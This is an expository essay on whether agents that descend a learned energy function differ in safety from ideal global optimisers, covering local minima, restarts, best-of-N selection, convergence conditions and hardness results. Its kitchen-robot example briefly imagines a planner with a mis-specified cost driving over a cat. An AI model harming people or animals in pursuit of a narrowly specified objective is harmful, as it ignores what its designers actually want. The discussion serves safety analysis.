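# Agents that descend an energy function and agents that optimise globally: how they differ and whether it matters for safety

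## Energy, utility and two ways of searching

An energy function gives every candidate answer or action a number, with lower numbers for more preferred candidates. The name comes from physics, where many systems settle into low-energy states, as a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom. In machine learning, an energy-based model answers a question by looking for a candidate with low energy. Some AI systems run this search while they are in use. They start with a guess, often a random one, and adjust it in small steps that lower the energy, until no small adjustment lowers it further.

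AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, often reason about an agent that finds the best of all the options open to it. Their arguments may not apply to a less powerful system that only descends an energy function from its starting point. Deciding which arguments carry over requires exact definitions and a little mathematics.

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, gave a formulation that is still in use. A model receives an observed input X, say the pixels of a photograph, and considers possible answers Y, say the labels "animal", "human figure", "airplane", "truck", "car" and "none of the above". The energy function E(Y, X) measures how badly the two fit together, and the model's answer is

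Y* = argmin E(Y, X)

where "argmin" means the candidate at which the function is smallest, as opposed to the smallest value itself. "Argmax" means the candidate at which a function is largest. With six labels the search is trivial: compute six energies and take the lowest. The same formula covers decisions. X is then the situation an agent faces, and Y is an action or a whole plan.

### Why the sign makes no difference

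Economists and decision theorists usually run the scale the other way. A utility function U gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and where the outcome is uncertain, an action scores its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent that maximises expected utility sounds quite unlike a system that settles into a state of low energy. But take any utility function over candidates and set

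E(y) = −U(y).

E(y) is lower than E(z) exactly when U(y) is higher than U(z), so argmin E and argmax U are the same candidate, or the same set of candidates if several tie for best.

The equivalence also holds step by step. The slope of E at any point is the slope of U with its sign reversed, so a downhill step on E lands at the same point as an uphill step of the same size on U. Someone who saw only the sequence of candidates could not tell whether the programmer had written down E or U.

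Researchers switch between the conventions freely. LeCun and colleagues noted that different technical communities call their energy function a "contrast function", "value function" or "negative log-likelihood function". Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat planning as energy minimisation, in which costs add to the energy and rewards subtract from it. The robot planner in *Semantic World Models* (2025) takes an action sequence from an existing policy and improves it by gradient ascent on a value. Its designers build this value from a list of questions about the future, the answers they would like and a weight for each. Negating the value would make the planner an energy-descending agent without changing its actions.

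A programmer who negates the function without also reversing the direction of search will search for the worst outcome instead of the best. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe do this on purpose, under the name "pessimization", minimising −f to find how bad the worst case of f can be.

"Energy minimiser" and "utility maximiser" describe the same agent unless we specify how it searches, because minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative. If a system is safer because it descends an energy function, the reason must lie in how it searches.

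### Searching for an answer and training a network

An energy-based model involves two searches, which are easy to confuse because both may use gradient descent. LeCun and colleagues distinguish them by what they minimise. Learning adjusts the network's weights to minimise a loss, which measures how well the energy function performs on a set of training examples. Inference minimises the energy itself, keeping the trained weights and the input fixed and varying only the answer.

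*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent system of this kind. The system starts from a random prediction, such as a random distribution over the possible next words of a text. The network takes in the context and the prediction and returns an energy. The system then computes how the energy would change if the prediction changed slightly, shifts the prediction in the direction that lowers the energy, and repeats these steps until the energy settles. This happens after training, so the network's weights don't change.

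In the slides of a talk, LeCun (2022) describes the corresponding loop for actions. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model (a neural network) predicts the result, and the actor adjusts the sequence to lower the predicted cost before sending the first action or two to the robot's motors. LeCun lists gradient descent, dynamic programming and tree search as ways to adjust the sequence, so very different search methods can use the same energy function.

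Local search is reputed to work well for training neural networks, and some theory supports this. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes the loss landscape as becoming simpler as networks grow, though one can construct bad examples at any finite size. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, review proofs that certain wide networks have "no bad basin", along with results showing that wide networks may still have local minima worse than the best. These findings about weights do not carry over to a search over actions, because the task determines how many numbers a plan contains, so nobody can add more to smooth the landscape. In one planning problem that *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) examines, the plan consists of fifty pairs of numbers, and the paper names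 local minima as one of the two main obstacles to gradient-based planning.

### Minima, basins and descent

A local minimum is a candidate whose energy is no higher than that of any nearby candidate. A global minimum is one whose energy is no higher than that of any other candidate. Every global minimum is also a local minimum, but a local minimum is often not global.

Local descent is run-time search that repeatedly moves a candidate a small step in the direction that lowers its energy. In its plainest form the rule is

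y(t+1) = y(t) − a ∇E(y(t))

where y(t) is the candidate after t steps, ∇E is the gradient (the slope of the energy in each direction in which the candidate can vary) and a is the step size. Where the ground is steep the candidate moves far, and where it is flat the candidate hardly moves. The basin of attraction of a local minimum is the set of starting points from which descent ends there, much as a river's basin is the land that drains into it.

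The ideal global optimiser is an imagined agent that always returns a global minimum, however much computation the search needs. It has no starting point and no basins of attraction.

An energy function of one variable is enough to show the difference:

E(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x

The squared term alone would give two equally deep valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hump between them. The term 0.3x tilts the curve so that the left valley is deeper. The slope, 4x³ − 4x + 0.3, is zero at three points. The global minimum is near x = −1.04, where E is about −0.31, and a local minimum is near x = 0.96, where E is about 0.29. The barrier between them peaks near x = 0.08, where E is about 1.01.

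Start descent at x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1. The slope there is −1.2, so the rule adds 0.12 and the candidate moves right, to 0.62. Start instead at x = −0.5, where the slope is 1.8, and the candidate moves left, to −0.68. The two runs go on like this:

| Step | x (start at 0.5) | Energy | x (start at −0.5) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | −0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.68 | 0.09 |
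| 2 | 0.74 | 0.42 | −0.86 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.30 | −1.02 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.29 | −1.04 | −0.31 |

Both runs followed the same rule on the same function, and both stopped where the slope is zero. The run that began at 0.5 ended with an energy about 0.60 higher than the other. More steps would not change this, because the rule multiplies the step size by the slope, which is zero there. To reach the better valley, the candidate would have to climb about 0.72 to the top of the barrier, which descent never does. Getting there would take, for example, a second run from a new starting point or random noise in the steps. The ideal global optimiser always returns −1.04.

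The word "small" in the definition of local descent matters. With a step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the run from 0.5 jumps to 1.7, then to about −11.5, and then diverges. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives the general rule in its section *Local Search for Optimization*: on a smooth function that has a minimum, gradient descent converges to a local minimum if the step is small enough, and may diverge if the step is too large.

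The stranded run has an energy of 0.29 and a slope of zero. Neither number shows whether there is a valley beyond the barrier, so they can't be used to detect that the run is stranded. Boyd and Vandenberghe list this among the compromises of local methods, which can handle very large problems but need an initial guess and give no indication of how far the result falls short of the best.

On some energy functions, descent and global optimisation reach the same answer. If there is only one valley, descent with a small enough step finds the bottom, which is the global minimum. Dai and Du point out that an ordinary network, which computes its answer f(x) in a single pass, also fits the energy framework. Its energy is the squared distance between the candidate and f(x), so the single pass lands exactly on the minimum. Formally, even a simple image classifier is therefore a global optimiser. An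 agent can also find the global minimum exactly by checking every option on a short list, or by using dynamic programming, which efficiently finds the best candidate when each one is a path through a suitable network of points and lines.

Outside such cases, exact search is mostly infeasible. LeCun and colleagues give two examples: reading a handwritten sentence, where the candidates are all English sentences, and restoring a damaged image, where the candidates are all possible images. They write that in many real situations the procedure returns an approximate result, which may or may not be the global minimum. For energies of that kind, the ideal global optimiser is a theoretical tool for reasoning about agents, and no existing machine can do what it does.

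### Three gaps

The gap between 0.29 and −0.31 shows only one way an agent can fall short, and confusing it with two others leads to mistakes in arguments about safety. For example, a robot might carry a tray of glasses across a kitchen and choose its path by descending a learned energy, which is an energy function computed by a trained network.

Suppose the first guess took the robot left around the table, and descent improved that route. Going right would have been shorter, and the network would have given it a lower energy, but no series of small improvements leads from one side of the table to the other. The difference in energy between the plan found and the best possible plan can be called the search gap. It measures only how far the search fell short, since both energies come from the same function.

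Or suppose the robot does find the plan with the lowest energy. The plan includes a sharp turn, and the network predicts that the glasses will stay upright, but they fall. The learned energy differs from the true cost, which is how bad the outcome is when the robot carries out the plan. This difference is the model gap, and better search does not correct the network's mistake.

Researchers can measure the model gap where they have a simulator. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does so on a two-dimensional slice through the space of action sequences. The slice passes through an expert's actions and two plans found by gradient descent, one using the original world model and one using a retrained version. The authors scored a grid of 50 by 50 action sequences under the learned models, then executed every sequence in the simulator and scored the results.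 The landscapes had broadly the same shape, and the valley around the expert's actions also appeared in the simulator. This is somewhat reassuring, but a slice through a known good solution covers very little of the space a planner might search, and the actions became physically implausible towards the edges of the slice.

The score in that experiment was a distance between learned representations of images, in the simulator as well as in the models. Running the actions in the simulator tested the models' predictions, but not whether the distance was the right thing to minimise. In the kitchen example, the designers may have written a cost that counts only seconds and broken glasses. A robot with perfect predictions and search would then drive over the cat, because the cost doesn't include harm to the cat. The difference between the true cost as the designers specified it and what people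 want is a specification gap, and neither more computation nor a more accurate network will close it.

The gaps can offset each other. If the network is wrong about the left side of the double valley, so that carrying out x = −1.04 would be a disaster, the run that got stuck at 0.96 avoids it by luck, while the ideal global optimiser chooses −1.04 every time. If instead the network is right about the left side and wrong about the right, the stuck agent is the dangerous one.

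Two questions remain about agents that descend an energy function. The first is whether more run-time computation closes the search gap, making such an agent something like the ideal global optimiser. The second is whether the agent is any safer while the gap remains.

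## Local minima and the starting point

The two runs in the double valley reached different answers only because they started in different places. Plain descent involves no randomness, so for a given energy function the result depends only on the starting point, the step size and the number of steps. The designers specified what they wanted in the energy function, which includes none of these.

*GLENS* (Li, Stellato and Beeson, 2026) shows this dependence by writing a solution as x*(x⁰; π, α), where x⁰ is the initial guess, π is the solver (the rule that turns each candidate into the next) and α stands for the details of the problem. An engineer who knows only the energy function can work out where descent could stop, but not which of those places the agent will reach.

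Step size can change which minimum descent reaches from the same starting point. Suppose descent on the double valley starts at x = −2, on the outer slope of the better valley. With a step size of 0.01, the candidate descends to the global minimum at −1.04. With the step size of 0.1 used earlier, the slope is so steep that the first step carries the candidate across the valley and over the barrier to 0.37, and it ends at the worse minimum. If it starts at −1.9 with the same step size, the first step lands at 0.05, just short of the top of the barrier, and the candidate returns to the better minimum.

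*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) proves that this sensitivity can become extreme. The paper studies a small problem from the theory of training, finding two vectors whose product equals a target number. When the step size is close to the largest at which descent still converges, an arbitrarily small change in the starting point can lead to a very different minimum. In the basic version of the problem, all the minima fit the target equally well, so the starting point affects which answer descent finds but not how good it is. Descent is stable with smaller steps, and the calculations below assume steps small enough that a candidate never jumps out of its basin.

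### Where the starting point comes from

Many systems start from random noise. The planner in *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) draws several candidate action sequences from a normal distribution and runs descent on each. Two searches in the same situation can therefore end in different local minima. Nobody can predict a single decision without knowing the random numbers, although repeated runs show how often each outcome occurs. A random action sequence also looks nothing like ordinary behaviour, so a network trained on ordinary examples may compute its energy inaccurately. For this reason, *An Outer-approximation Guided Optimization Approach for Constrained Neural Network Inverse Problems* (2020) takes its starting points from the training data, which may keep the solutions where the network is accurate.

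A fixed starting point removes the randomness, but it can lead to a poor result on every run. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* starts with all actions at zero and the intermediate states near a straight line to the goal. The paper reports that updates without noise often settled into a bad basin, such as a straight route that ignores a wall.

Robots and vehicles replan many times a second, usually starting from the previous plan, which is called a warm start. The controller drops the part it has already carried out, shifts the rest forward and fills the gap at the end with zeros or a copy of the last command. *Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking with Learned Dynamics* (2021) notes that if the old plan satisfied all the constraints, the shifted plan does too, except perhaps at its last step. Warm starts make behaviour smooth and easy to predict for anyone who has been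 watching, but they also make it depend on history. Two robots with the same energy function, in the same kitchen, may go round the table in opposite directions because of what each was doing a second ago.

Warm starts work badly when the situation changes suddenly. Sharony, Yang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who appears in front of a self-driving car (*Learning Multiple Initial Solutions to Optimization Problems*, 2024). The old plan is then a poor starting point, and the optimiser may not find a good new plan in the time it has. Bouzidi, Yao and colleagues note that when an optimiser fails, controllers commonly repeat their last command, which makes things worse if the scene is still changing (*Learning-Aided Warmstart of Model Predictive Control in Uncertain Fast-Changing Traffic*, 2023).

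The alternative is to train a network to propose the first guess. In *Semantic World Models*, the policy that supplies this guess also narrows the planner's search space. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) starts from the action its trained policy would have taken, makes K gradient steps, and executes whichever of the K + 1 candidates has the highest predicted return. Because the candidates include the policy's own action, the predicted return of the chosen action is never lower than that of the policy's action. Starting from a network's proposal keeps the agent near the behaviour the network learned, and engineers can inspect the proposals before the search begins.

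*Faster Model Predictive Control via Self-Supervised Initialization Learning* (2024) argues that this arrangement is safer than letting the network control the robot directly, because the network affects only the starting point and the controller still enforces its constraints. This is a fair argument about constraints, but the starting point may still determine which permitted plan the robot carries out.

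A single proposed start gives the optimiser no alternatives, and it can be a bad compromise. If half the training examples go left around a table and half go right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will propose a path between them, which runs into the table. Sharony and colleagues therefore train one network to propose several different starts. One of their training methods corrects only the proposal closest to the known solution, which leaves the others free to cover other possibilities. If the proposals include the usual warm start and each start gets its own optimiser, the best solution found can't score worse than the one from the warm start alone.

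Bouzidi and colleagues get varied routes from a network that predicts how traffic will move. They put two routes in the same class if one can bend into the other without crossing an obstacle, so passing a parked car on the left and passing it on the right are in different classes. Their system improves a rough proposal for each predicted manoeuvre, compares the results with the old plan, and starts from whichever scores best.

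The agent must improve each start before comparing them, because a start's energy is a poor guide to the energy of the minimum it leads to. In the double valley, a start at 0.8 has an energy of 0.37 and a start at −0.3 has an energy of 0.74, but the start at 0.8 leads to the worse minimum.

### Restarts and best-of-N

Suppose a random start falls in the best basin with probability p. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all miss it with probability

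(1 − p)^N.

If each restart reaches the global minimum with probability p, the chance that N independent restarts all miss it is (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of success, this has to be at most 0.05, which for small p means N of about 3/p. In the double valley, where p is about 0.52, five restarts are enough. The agent needs about 300 if p is 0.01 and about 3,000 if p is 0.001.

An agent rarely knows p. After 300 restarts, it has a 74% chance of having missed a basin with p = 0.001, and nothing in the 300 results would reveal the miss. A good proposal network helps by raising p. If it raises p from 0.001 to 0.1, the number of restarts needed falls from about 3,000 to 29. If the network never proposes a start in the best basin, p is zero and no number of restarts will help.

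Keeping the lowest-energy result of N restarts is an example of best-of-N selection. This method is also common with language models, where a system generates n answers to a question, scores them and returns the best-scoring one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the selected answer beats a single fresh answer with probability n/(n + 1). Each of the n + 1 independent answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one is best with probability only 1/(n + 1).

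The same paper gives a formula for how far selection moves the system from its unselected behaviour:

log(n) − (n − 1)/n.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 4.7 for 300 samples and 7.0 for 3,000, so each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out that the formula is an upper bound. In one of its examples, the divergence levels off at log 2 and the win rate at 0.75 as the number of samples grows. Descent into two equally likely basins gives the same figures, if a tie counts as half a win. Once the agent reliably finds the better basin, further restarts don't improve the result. In general, the divergence can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the probability that a single descent ends in the best basin.

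### Fifty valleys at once

The double valley had one coordinate, so restarts solved it easily. Now take 50 coordinates, each with its own copy of the same curve, and add the energies:

E(x₁, …, x₅₀) = Σ [(xᵢ² − 1)² + 0.3xᵢ]

Each coordinate can settle on the left or the right, which gives 2⁵⁰ local minima, about a quadrillion. Only one is the global minimum, with every coordinate at −1.04.

If each starting coordinate is drawn uniformly from the range −2 to 2, it has a probability of about 0.52 of starting on the correct side of the barrier, whose top is near 0.08. The probability that all 50 do so is 0.52⁵⁰, or about 6 in 10¹⁵ (using the unrounded value). A 95% chance of success would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ restarts, or about 17 years at a million restarts a second.

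Restarts bring some improvement before then, but each further gain takes more runs than the last. A typical run gets 26 coordinates right, the best of a thousand runs gets about 37, and the best of a million gets about 42.

The problem is much easier for a searcher that uses the fact that the energy is a sum of separate terms. It can run descent on each coordinate from −1 and from 1 and keep the lower result, which solves the whole problem with certainty in 100 one-coordinate trials. Ten ordinary restarts also succeed about 97% of the time if the searcher builds a new candidate from the best value found for each coordinate. The descent runs are the same as in best-of-N, but the searcher compares their results coordinate by coordinate instead of choosing the best complete result.

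A searcher can also do well with less knowledge. Li and colleagues describe basin hopping, in which a searcher disturbs the best minimum found so far and runs descent again. If each disturbance redraws one randomly chosen coordinate and the searcher keeps only improvements, it reaches the global minimum after about 360 further descents on average.

Real plans don't divide into fully independent parts, because an early turn changes the effect of every later action. But they have some structure that a network can learn to use. Two recent planners show how much computation this may save. The baseline for both is the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around those.

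*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to produce a first plan and then correct it three times, using the world model's prediction of where each version leads. A penalty during training discourages actions unlike those in the data. Each decision uses 20 predicted steps, compared with 45,000 for the paper's cross-entropy planner, and the paper reports higher success than that planner on all four of its tasks. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) tests the released system on 16 scenes of a block-pushing task. The system solved all 16 in under 6 seconds of total planning time, while a gradient-based planner solved 7 in 218 seconds. Chen cautions that the controllers differ in several ways and that the scenes may have been in the public models' training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a learned first plan.

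The planner in Sommer and Schilling (2026), *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, always starts from an all-zero plan and learns how to update it. A network takes the current plan, its predicted value and the gradient, and outputs a change to the plan. On a task where the agent must find a doorway between two rooms, this planner succeeded 99.3% of the time at the longer distance with one world model, using 9 simulated plans per decision. The cross-entropy method, using the same learned score, succeeded 73% of the time with 9,000 simulated plans. Another partly learned planner succeeded 92.7% of the time with 256.

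These figures are self-reported, but they agree with the 50-coordinate example, where knowledge of the problem also replaced a great deal of search. The learned update can also ignore the gradient and take large steps, so it is no longer strictly local descent.

### When search trains the next starting point

So far the proposal network has stayed fixed, but a system can also train it on the results of its searches, so that the next search starts from a better guess. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls this expert iteration. A search procedure, the "expert", finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate those moves and then guides the next round of search. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, as a system of this type.

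AlphaZero's network guides a tree search and is then trained on the results. The search can find strong moves far from what the network would have proposed. The same cycle can also use gradient descent. *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (2017) trains a policy network on actions found by a gradient-based planner, and suggests that the network could supply the planner's next starting plans.

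Repeating the cycle on one fixed problem would add little, because if descent ends at 0.96 and the network learns to propose 0.96, the next search starts at the bottom of the same valley. The gain comes from learning across many situations. The tilt of the double valley, 0.3 until now, could vary from one situation to the next. When the tilt is above about 1.54, the right-hand valley disappears, and descent from any reasonable start ends on the left. A network trained on those easy cases learns to propose starts on the left. If it still does this at a tilt of 0.3, descent begins in the better basin, and the agent reaches the lower minimum even though none of its searches has climbed the barrier between the valleys.

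Training can therefore move an agent's proposals far from where they started, even if every search is short. Suppose each search moves the plan at most a distance d from the network's proposal, and the network then learns to propose the result. After 100 rounds, the proposal may have moved by up to 100d. An engineer who checks only the distance between each plan and the current proposal would never see a movement larger than d.

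## What extra search can and cannot guarantee

An agent that keeps the best candidate it has found can't do worse, by its own energy function, when it gets more steps or restarts. But this doesn't guarantee that extra search will improve the result at a dependable rate. The smooth-conversion claim is the stronger assumption that, as the search budget grows, the energy found approaches the global minimum steadily, without long plateaus or sudden thresholds. If this is true, every improvement in hardware makes an agent that descends an energy function more like the ideal global optimiser.

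The weaker claim that the search gap eventually closes is nearly always true but of little use. Random restarts in a bounded region will eventually find the best basin, but with the fifty valleys that took about 17 years at a million restarts a second. The smooth-conversion claim is about how fast the gap closes. One way to test it is to require every doubling of the budget to remove a fixed share of the remaining gap, say a fifth. The claim fails this test with the fifty valleys. Each wrong coordinate adds about 0.60 to the energy, so the best of a thousand restarts is about 7.8 above the global minimum and the best of a million is about 4.8 above it. Going from a thousand restarts to a million takes about ten doublings, so each doubling removed just under 5% of the remaining gap on average.

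### Energies that descent can solve

Every local minimum of a convex energy is provably global. An energy is convex if the straight line joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl is convex, but the double valley is not. If a candidate y is not a global minimum, some other candidate z has lower energy. The line from y to z then slopes downward, and the graph lies on or below that line, so the energy falls as soon as a candidate moves from y towards z. Therefore y is not a local minimum.

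Nesterov's lecture slides *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (2012) show that, on a smooth convex function, descent guarantees a gap between the current energy and the minimum of at most a constant times 1/k after k steps, so doubling the steps halves the guaranteed gap. A refined method that also uses information from earlier steps achieves 1/k², and in high dimensions no method that relies on gradients alone can guarantee a faster rate. These guarantees cover only the energy. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that on some smooth convex functions the candidate approaches the best one arbitrarily slowly, so two runs with almost equal energies can end with quite different plans.

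Descent can succeed without convexity. In 1963 Polyak and Łojasiewicz separately published a condition that guarantees success and that some non-convex functions satisfy, now called the Polyak-Łojasiewicz or PL condition:

½‖∇E(y)‖² ≥ μ(E(y) − E*) for every y

Here ‖∇E(y)‖ is the steepness of E at y, E* is the energy of the global minimum and μ is a positive constant. Under this condition, E must be steep wherever E(y) is far above E*. The steepness can be zero only where E(y) = E*, so descent cannot get stuck anywhere else.

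The PL condition also bounds how fast gradient descent converges. Let C be an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes. With a step size of 1/C, each step lowers the energy by at least ‖∇E‖²/(2C), which under the PL condition is at least μ/C times the remaining gap between the current energy and the global minimum. After k steps, at most (1 − μ/C)^k of the original gap is left, a rate known as linear convergence.

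*The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2026) gives the example x² + 3 sin²(x). As x decreases from 3, the slope falls from about 5.2 to about 1.5 near x = 2.2 and then grows again, so the curve is not convex. But the slope reaches zero only at the global minimum, x = 0. Here μ is about 0.175 and C is 8, which guarantees that the gap shrinks to a hundredth of its size within 208 steps, though descent from x = 3 needs only eight.

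The double valley violates the PL condition at x = 0.96, where the slope is zero but the energy is 0.60 above its lowest value. *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* (Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani, 2022) proves that for smooth functions the PL condition is both necessary and sufficient for linear convergence to the lowest value. An engineer who expects every step to remove a fixed share of the remaining gap to that value, wherever the search starts, is therefore assuming the PL condition.

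This is a strong assumption to make about a planner. Karimi and colleagues report that they know of no simple way to check the condition, and that μ can be so small that the guaranteed speed is useless. They also point out that the sum of two PL functions need not be PL, which matters because designers usually build a planning cost by adding terms. For example, two copies of the curve above, one shifted so that its minimum is at −π/2 and the other so that its minimum is at π/2, each satisfy the condition, but their sum has a hump at zero and two valleys, near −1.14 and 1.14. If the designer gives the second copy a weight of 0.8, the right-hand valley is about 1.4 higher than the left-hand one, and descent that starts to the right of the hump stops at the worse minimum.

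### A pit in a flat landscape

At the other extreme, the searcher may know almost nothing about the energy. A black-box method learns about it only by evaluating it at chosen candidates. Suppose a candidate consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the energy changes by at most L times the largest change in any of them. Nesterov proves that a method which guarantees an answer within ε of the global minimum needs at least

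(L/2ε)^n

evaluations in the worst case. With ten numbers, L = 2 and an accuracy of 0.01, this is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. At a billion evaluations a second, they would take about 3,200 years.

The proof uses an adversary who makes up the energy function during the search. Cutting each of the ten sides of the region into 100 parts gives 10²⁰ small boxes. The adversary answers every query with zero. If the searcher stops before making 10²⁰ queries, at least one box contains no query, and the adversary can put a pit there without contradicting any earlier answer. The box extends 0.005 from its centre in each direction, so a steepness of 2 allows a pit 0.01 deep. A cleverer search could save little, because *Topics in Convex Optimisation* (Fawzi, 2019) shows that checking a regular grid needs at most (L/2ε + 2)^n evaluations, which here is about 1.2 × 10²⁰.

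The claim that a larger search budget converts smoothly into better results fails for this energy function. The best energy found stays at zero until a query happens to fall in the pit, then drops suddenly.

The theorem assumes that the searcher can measure energies but not gradients. Access to gradients wouldn't help a real agent here, because the energy is constant everywhere outside the pit. The theorem also applies only to guaranteed success, and a random search might find the pit by chance. But if the pit is equally likely to be in any box, N evaluations find it with probability at most N/10²⁰.

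The required accuracy matters much more. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the bound falls to 10¹⁰ evaluations, or ten seconds at the same speed. A rough answer in ten dimensions is therefore affordable. The fifty pairs of numbers in the plan mentioned earlier make a hundred dimensions, where even the rough answer would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations. (Planners that list sequences of separate actions face similar growth as they look further ahead.)

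The result for Nesterov's pit depends mostly on the assumption that the searcher knows nothing except the limit on steepness. The fifty valleys have five times as many dimensions, but a searcher who knew that their energy was a sum of separate terms solved them in 100 short runs.

### Quick to check, slow to find

Knowing the energy function completely may not be enough either. In 3-SAT, the searcher must set variables to true or false to satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a stated value, as in "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, Du, Li and colleagues (2022) define the energy as the number of violated clauses, so an assignment with zero energy solves the problem.

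A clause about three variables rules out exactly one of their eight possible assignments. Seven such clauses can rule out everything except "all true". The energy is then 0 for that assignment and 1 for each of the other seven. If a search starts from "all false" and changes one variable at a time, the energy does not fall until the search reaches "all true". With three variables, the search can try all eight assignments, but each added variable doubles the number to try.

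Finding an assignment that satisfies every clause is believed to be slow, even though checking one takes one pass through the clauses. Many computer scientists accept the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that in the worst case the time needed to decide whether a solution exists grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Du and colleagues use this difference to argue for learning energies. A network that computes the energy can be small because it only has to check answers, whereas one that produces the answer in a single pass has to find it, and for the hardest problems would have to be exponentially large. This is a good reason to learn an energy function, but it shifts the difficult work to the run-time search. If descent reached zero energy in a modest number of steps whenever a solution existed, the small network and the descent rule together would solve 3-SAT quickly,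 which the hypothesis rules out. The search budget must therefore grow exponentially on the worst problems. The hypothesis covers every algorithm, so this limit still applies if the search uses restarts or random noise, or treats the variables as numbers between 0 and 1 so that they have gradients.

Unlike an agent in the double valley, a 3-SAT searcher can check whether it has reached the lowest possible energy, because the energy is never below zero. But if it gets stuck at an energy of 1, it can't determine whether it has missed a solution or none exists.

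### Local minima can be hard too

Descent usually reaches a local minimum on a smooth function without constraints, but constraints make this harder. A robot's commands, for instance, have upper and lower limits, which confine its plans to a region with flat sides, called a polytope.

The energy x² + y² − 3xy, where neither x nor y may be negative, has zero slope at the origin, and increasing either variable alone raises it. But increasing both from zero to the same value t lowers the energy to −t². The origin is therefore not a local minimum, but testing each variable separately would not reveal this. With many variables, a search might have to test every combination of them to find a direction that lowers the energy. Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that checking whether a given point is a local minimum is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose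 solutions a computer can check quickly.

Finding a local minimum can be as intractable as checking one, as Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) show in *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function*. They consider energies made only of squares, products of two variables and simpler terms, over a polytope. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a local minimum of such an energy, or even a point within distance cⁿ of one, where n is the number of variables and c is any constant. P = NP would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable, which few researchers believe.

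Descent often reaches only a point where no small move gives a first-order improvement. Without constraints, an approximate version of such a point is easy to reach. As long as the steepness exceeds δ, each step of size 1/C lowers the energy by at least δ²/(2C), and the number of such steps is limited because the energy has a lowest value. But each further decimal place in δ can require a hundred times as many steps. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley et al., 2020) proves that finding a stopping point of descent on a polytope is as hard as any problem in both of the complexity classes PPAD and PLS, and gives reasons to think that some of those problems are hard.

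An agent with a limited budget often stops where the energy function is nearly flat, which may not be a local minimum. Extra steps may still lower the energy considerably, and an engineer who mistook the first plateau for a local minimum would underestimate what the agent can reach.

### When good answers lie far apart

These hardness results concern worst cases, which may be rare. Research on random problems studies typical cases. In *The Overlap Gap Property*, Gamarnik (2021) describes a club of N members in which about half of all pairs know each other. The task is to find the largest group whose members all know one another. When N is large, this group has about 2 log₂ N members. A very simple method finds a group half that size, and in 1976 the computer scientist Richard Karp challenged others to do better. No one has found a fast method that does. If the energy is minus the size of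 the group, all known fast methods stall about halfway to the global minimum.

Gamarnik explains such stalls by the overlap gap property. A problem has this property if any two near-optimal answers are either close together or far apart, never in between. In the club, two groups of 1.8 log₂ N members almost certainly share either less than about 26% of their members or more than about 85%.

This gap defeats any stable algorithm, meaning one whose answer changes only slightly when the problem changes slightly. We can turn one club into another, unrelated club by going through the pairs of people one at a time and deciding afresh at random whether they know each other. The near-optimal groups in the last club are far from those in the first, so the algorithm's answer has to change a lot overall. Because the algorithm is stable, the answer changes only slightly at each step, so at some step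 it must lie inside the gap, at a distance from the first answer where there are no near-optimal groups. The algorithm fails on the club at that step. Each club in the sequence is as random as the first, so this is a failure on a typical problem.

Versions of this argument rule out several broad classes of algorithms, including one close to local descent. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems* (Gamarnik, Jagannath and Wein, 2020) includes Langevin dynamics in its results, which is gradient descent with random noise added to each step. The paper's test problem is the spin glass, a model from physics in which N numbers interact through random and often conflicting terms.

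Sellke (2023) calculates exactly where short runs stall in one family of spin glasses when there is very little noise, in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*. If each term multiplies three of the numbers, the formula gives an energy of −1.633 per number, which is only about 1.4% short of the global minimum of about −1.657. A run that stalls can therefore miss half of what is possible, as in the club, or hardly anything. The stalling energy also depends on the details of the model. *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (2019) reports that when some terms multiply three numbers and others four, the dynamics reaches energies clearly below the level that earlier theory predicted.

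Longer runs might succeed, but Gamarnik conjectures that Langevin dynamics fails on these problems unless it runs for a time exponential in N. If he is right, the budget curve has a plateau far longer than any practical run.

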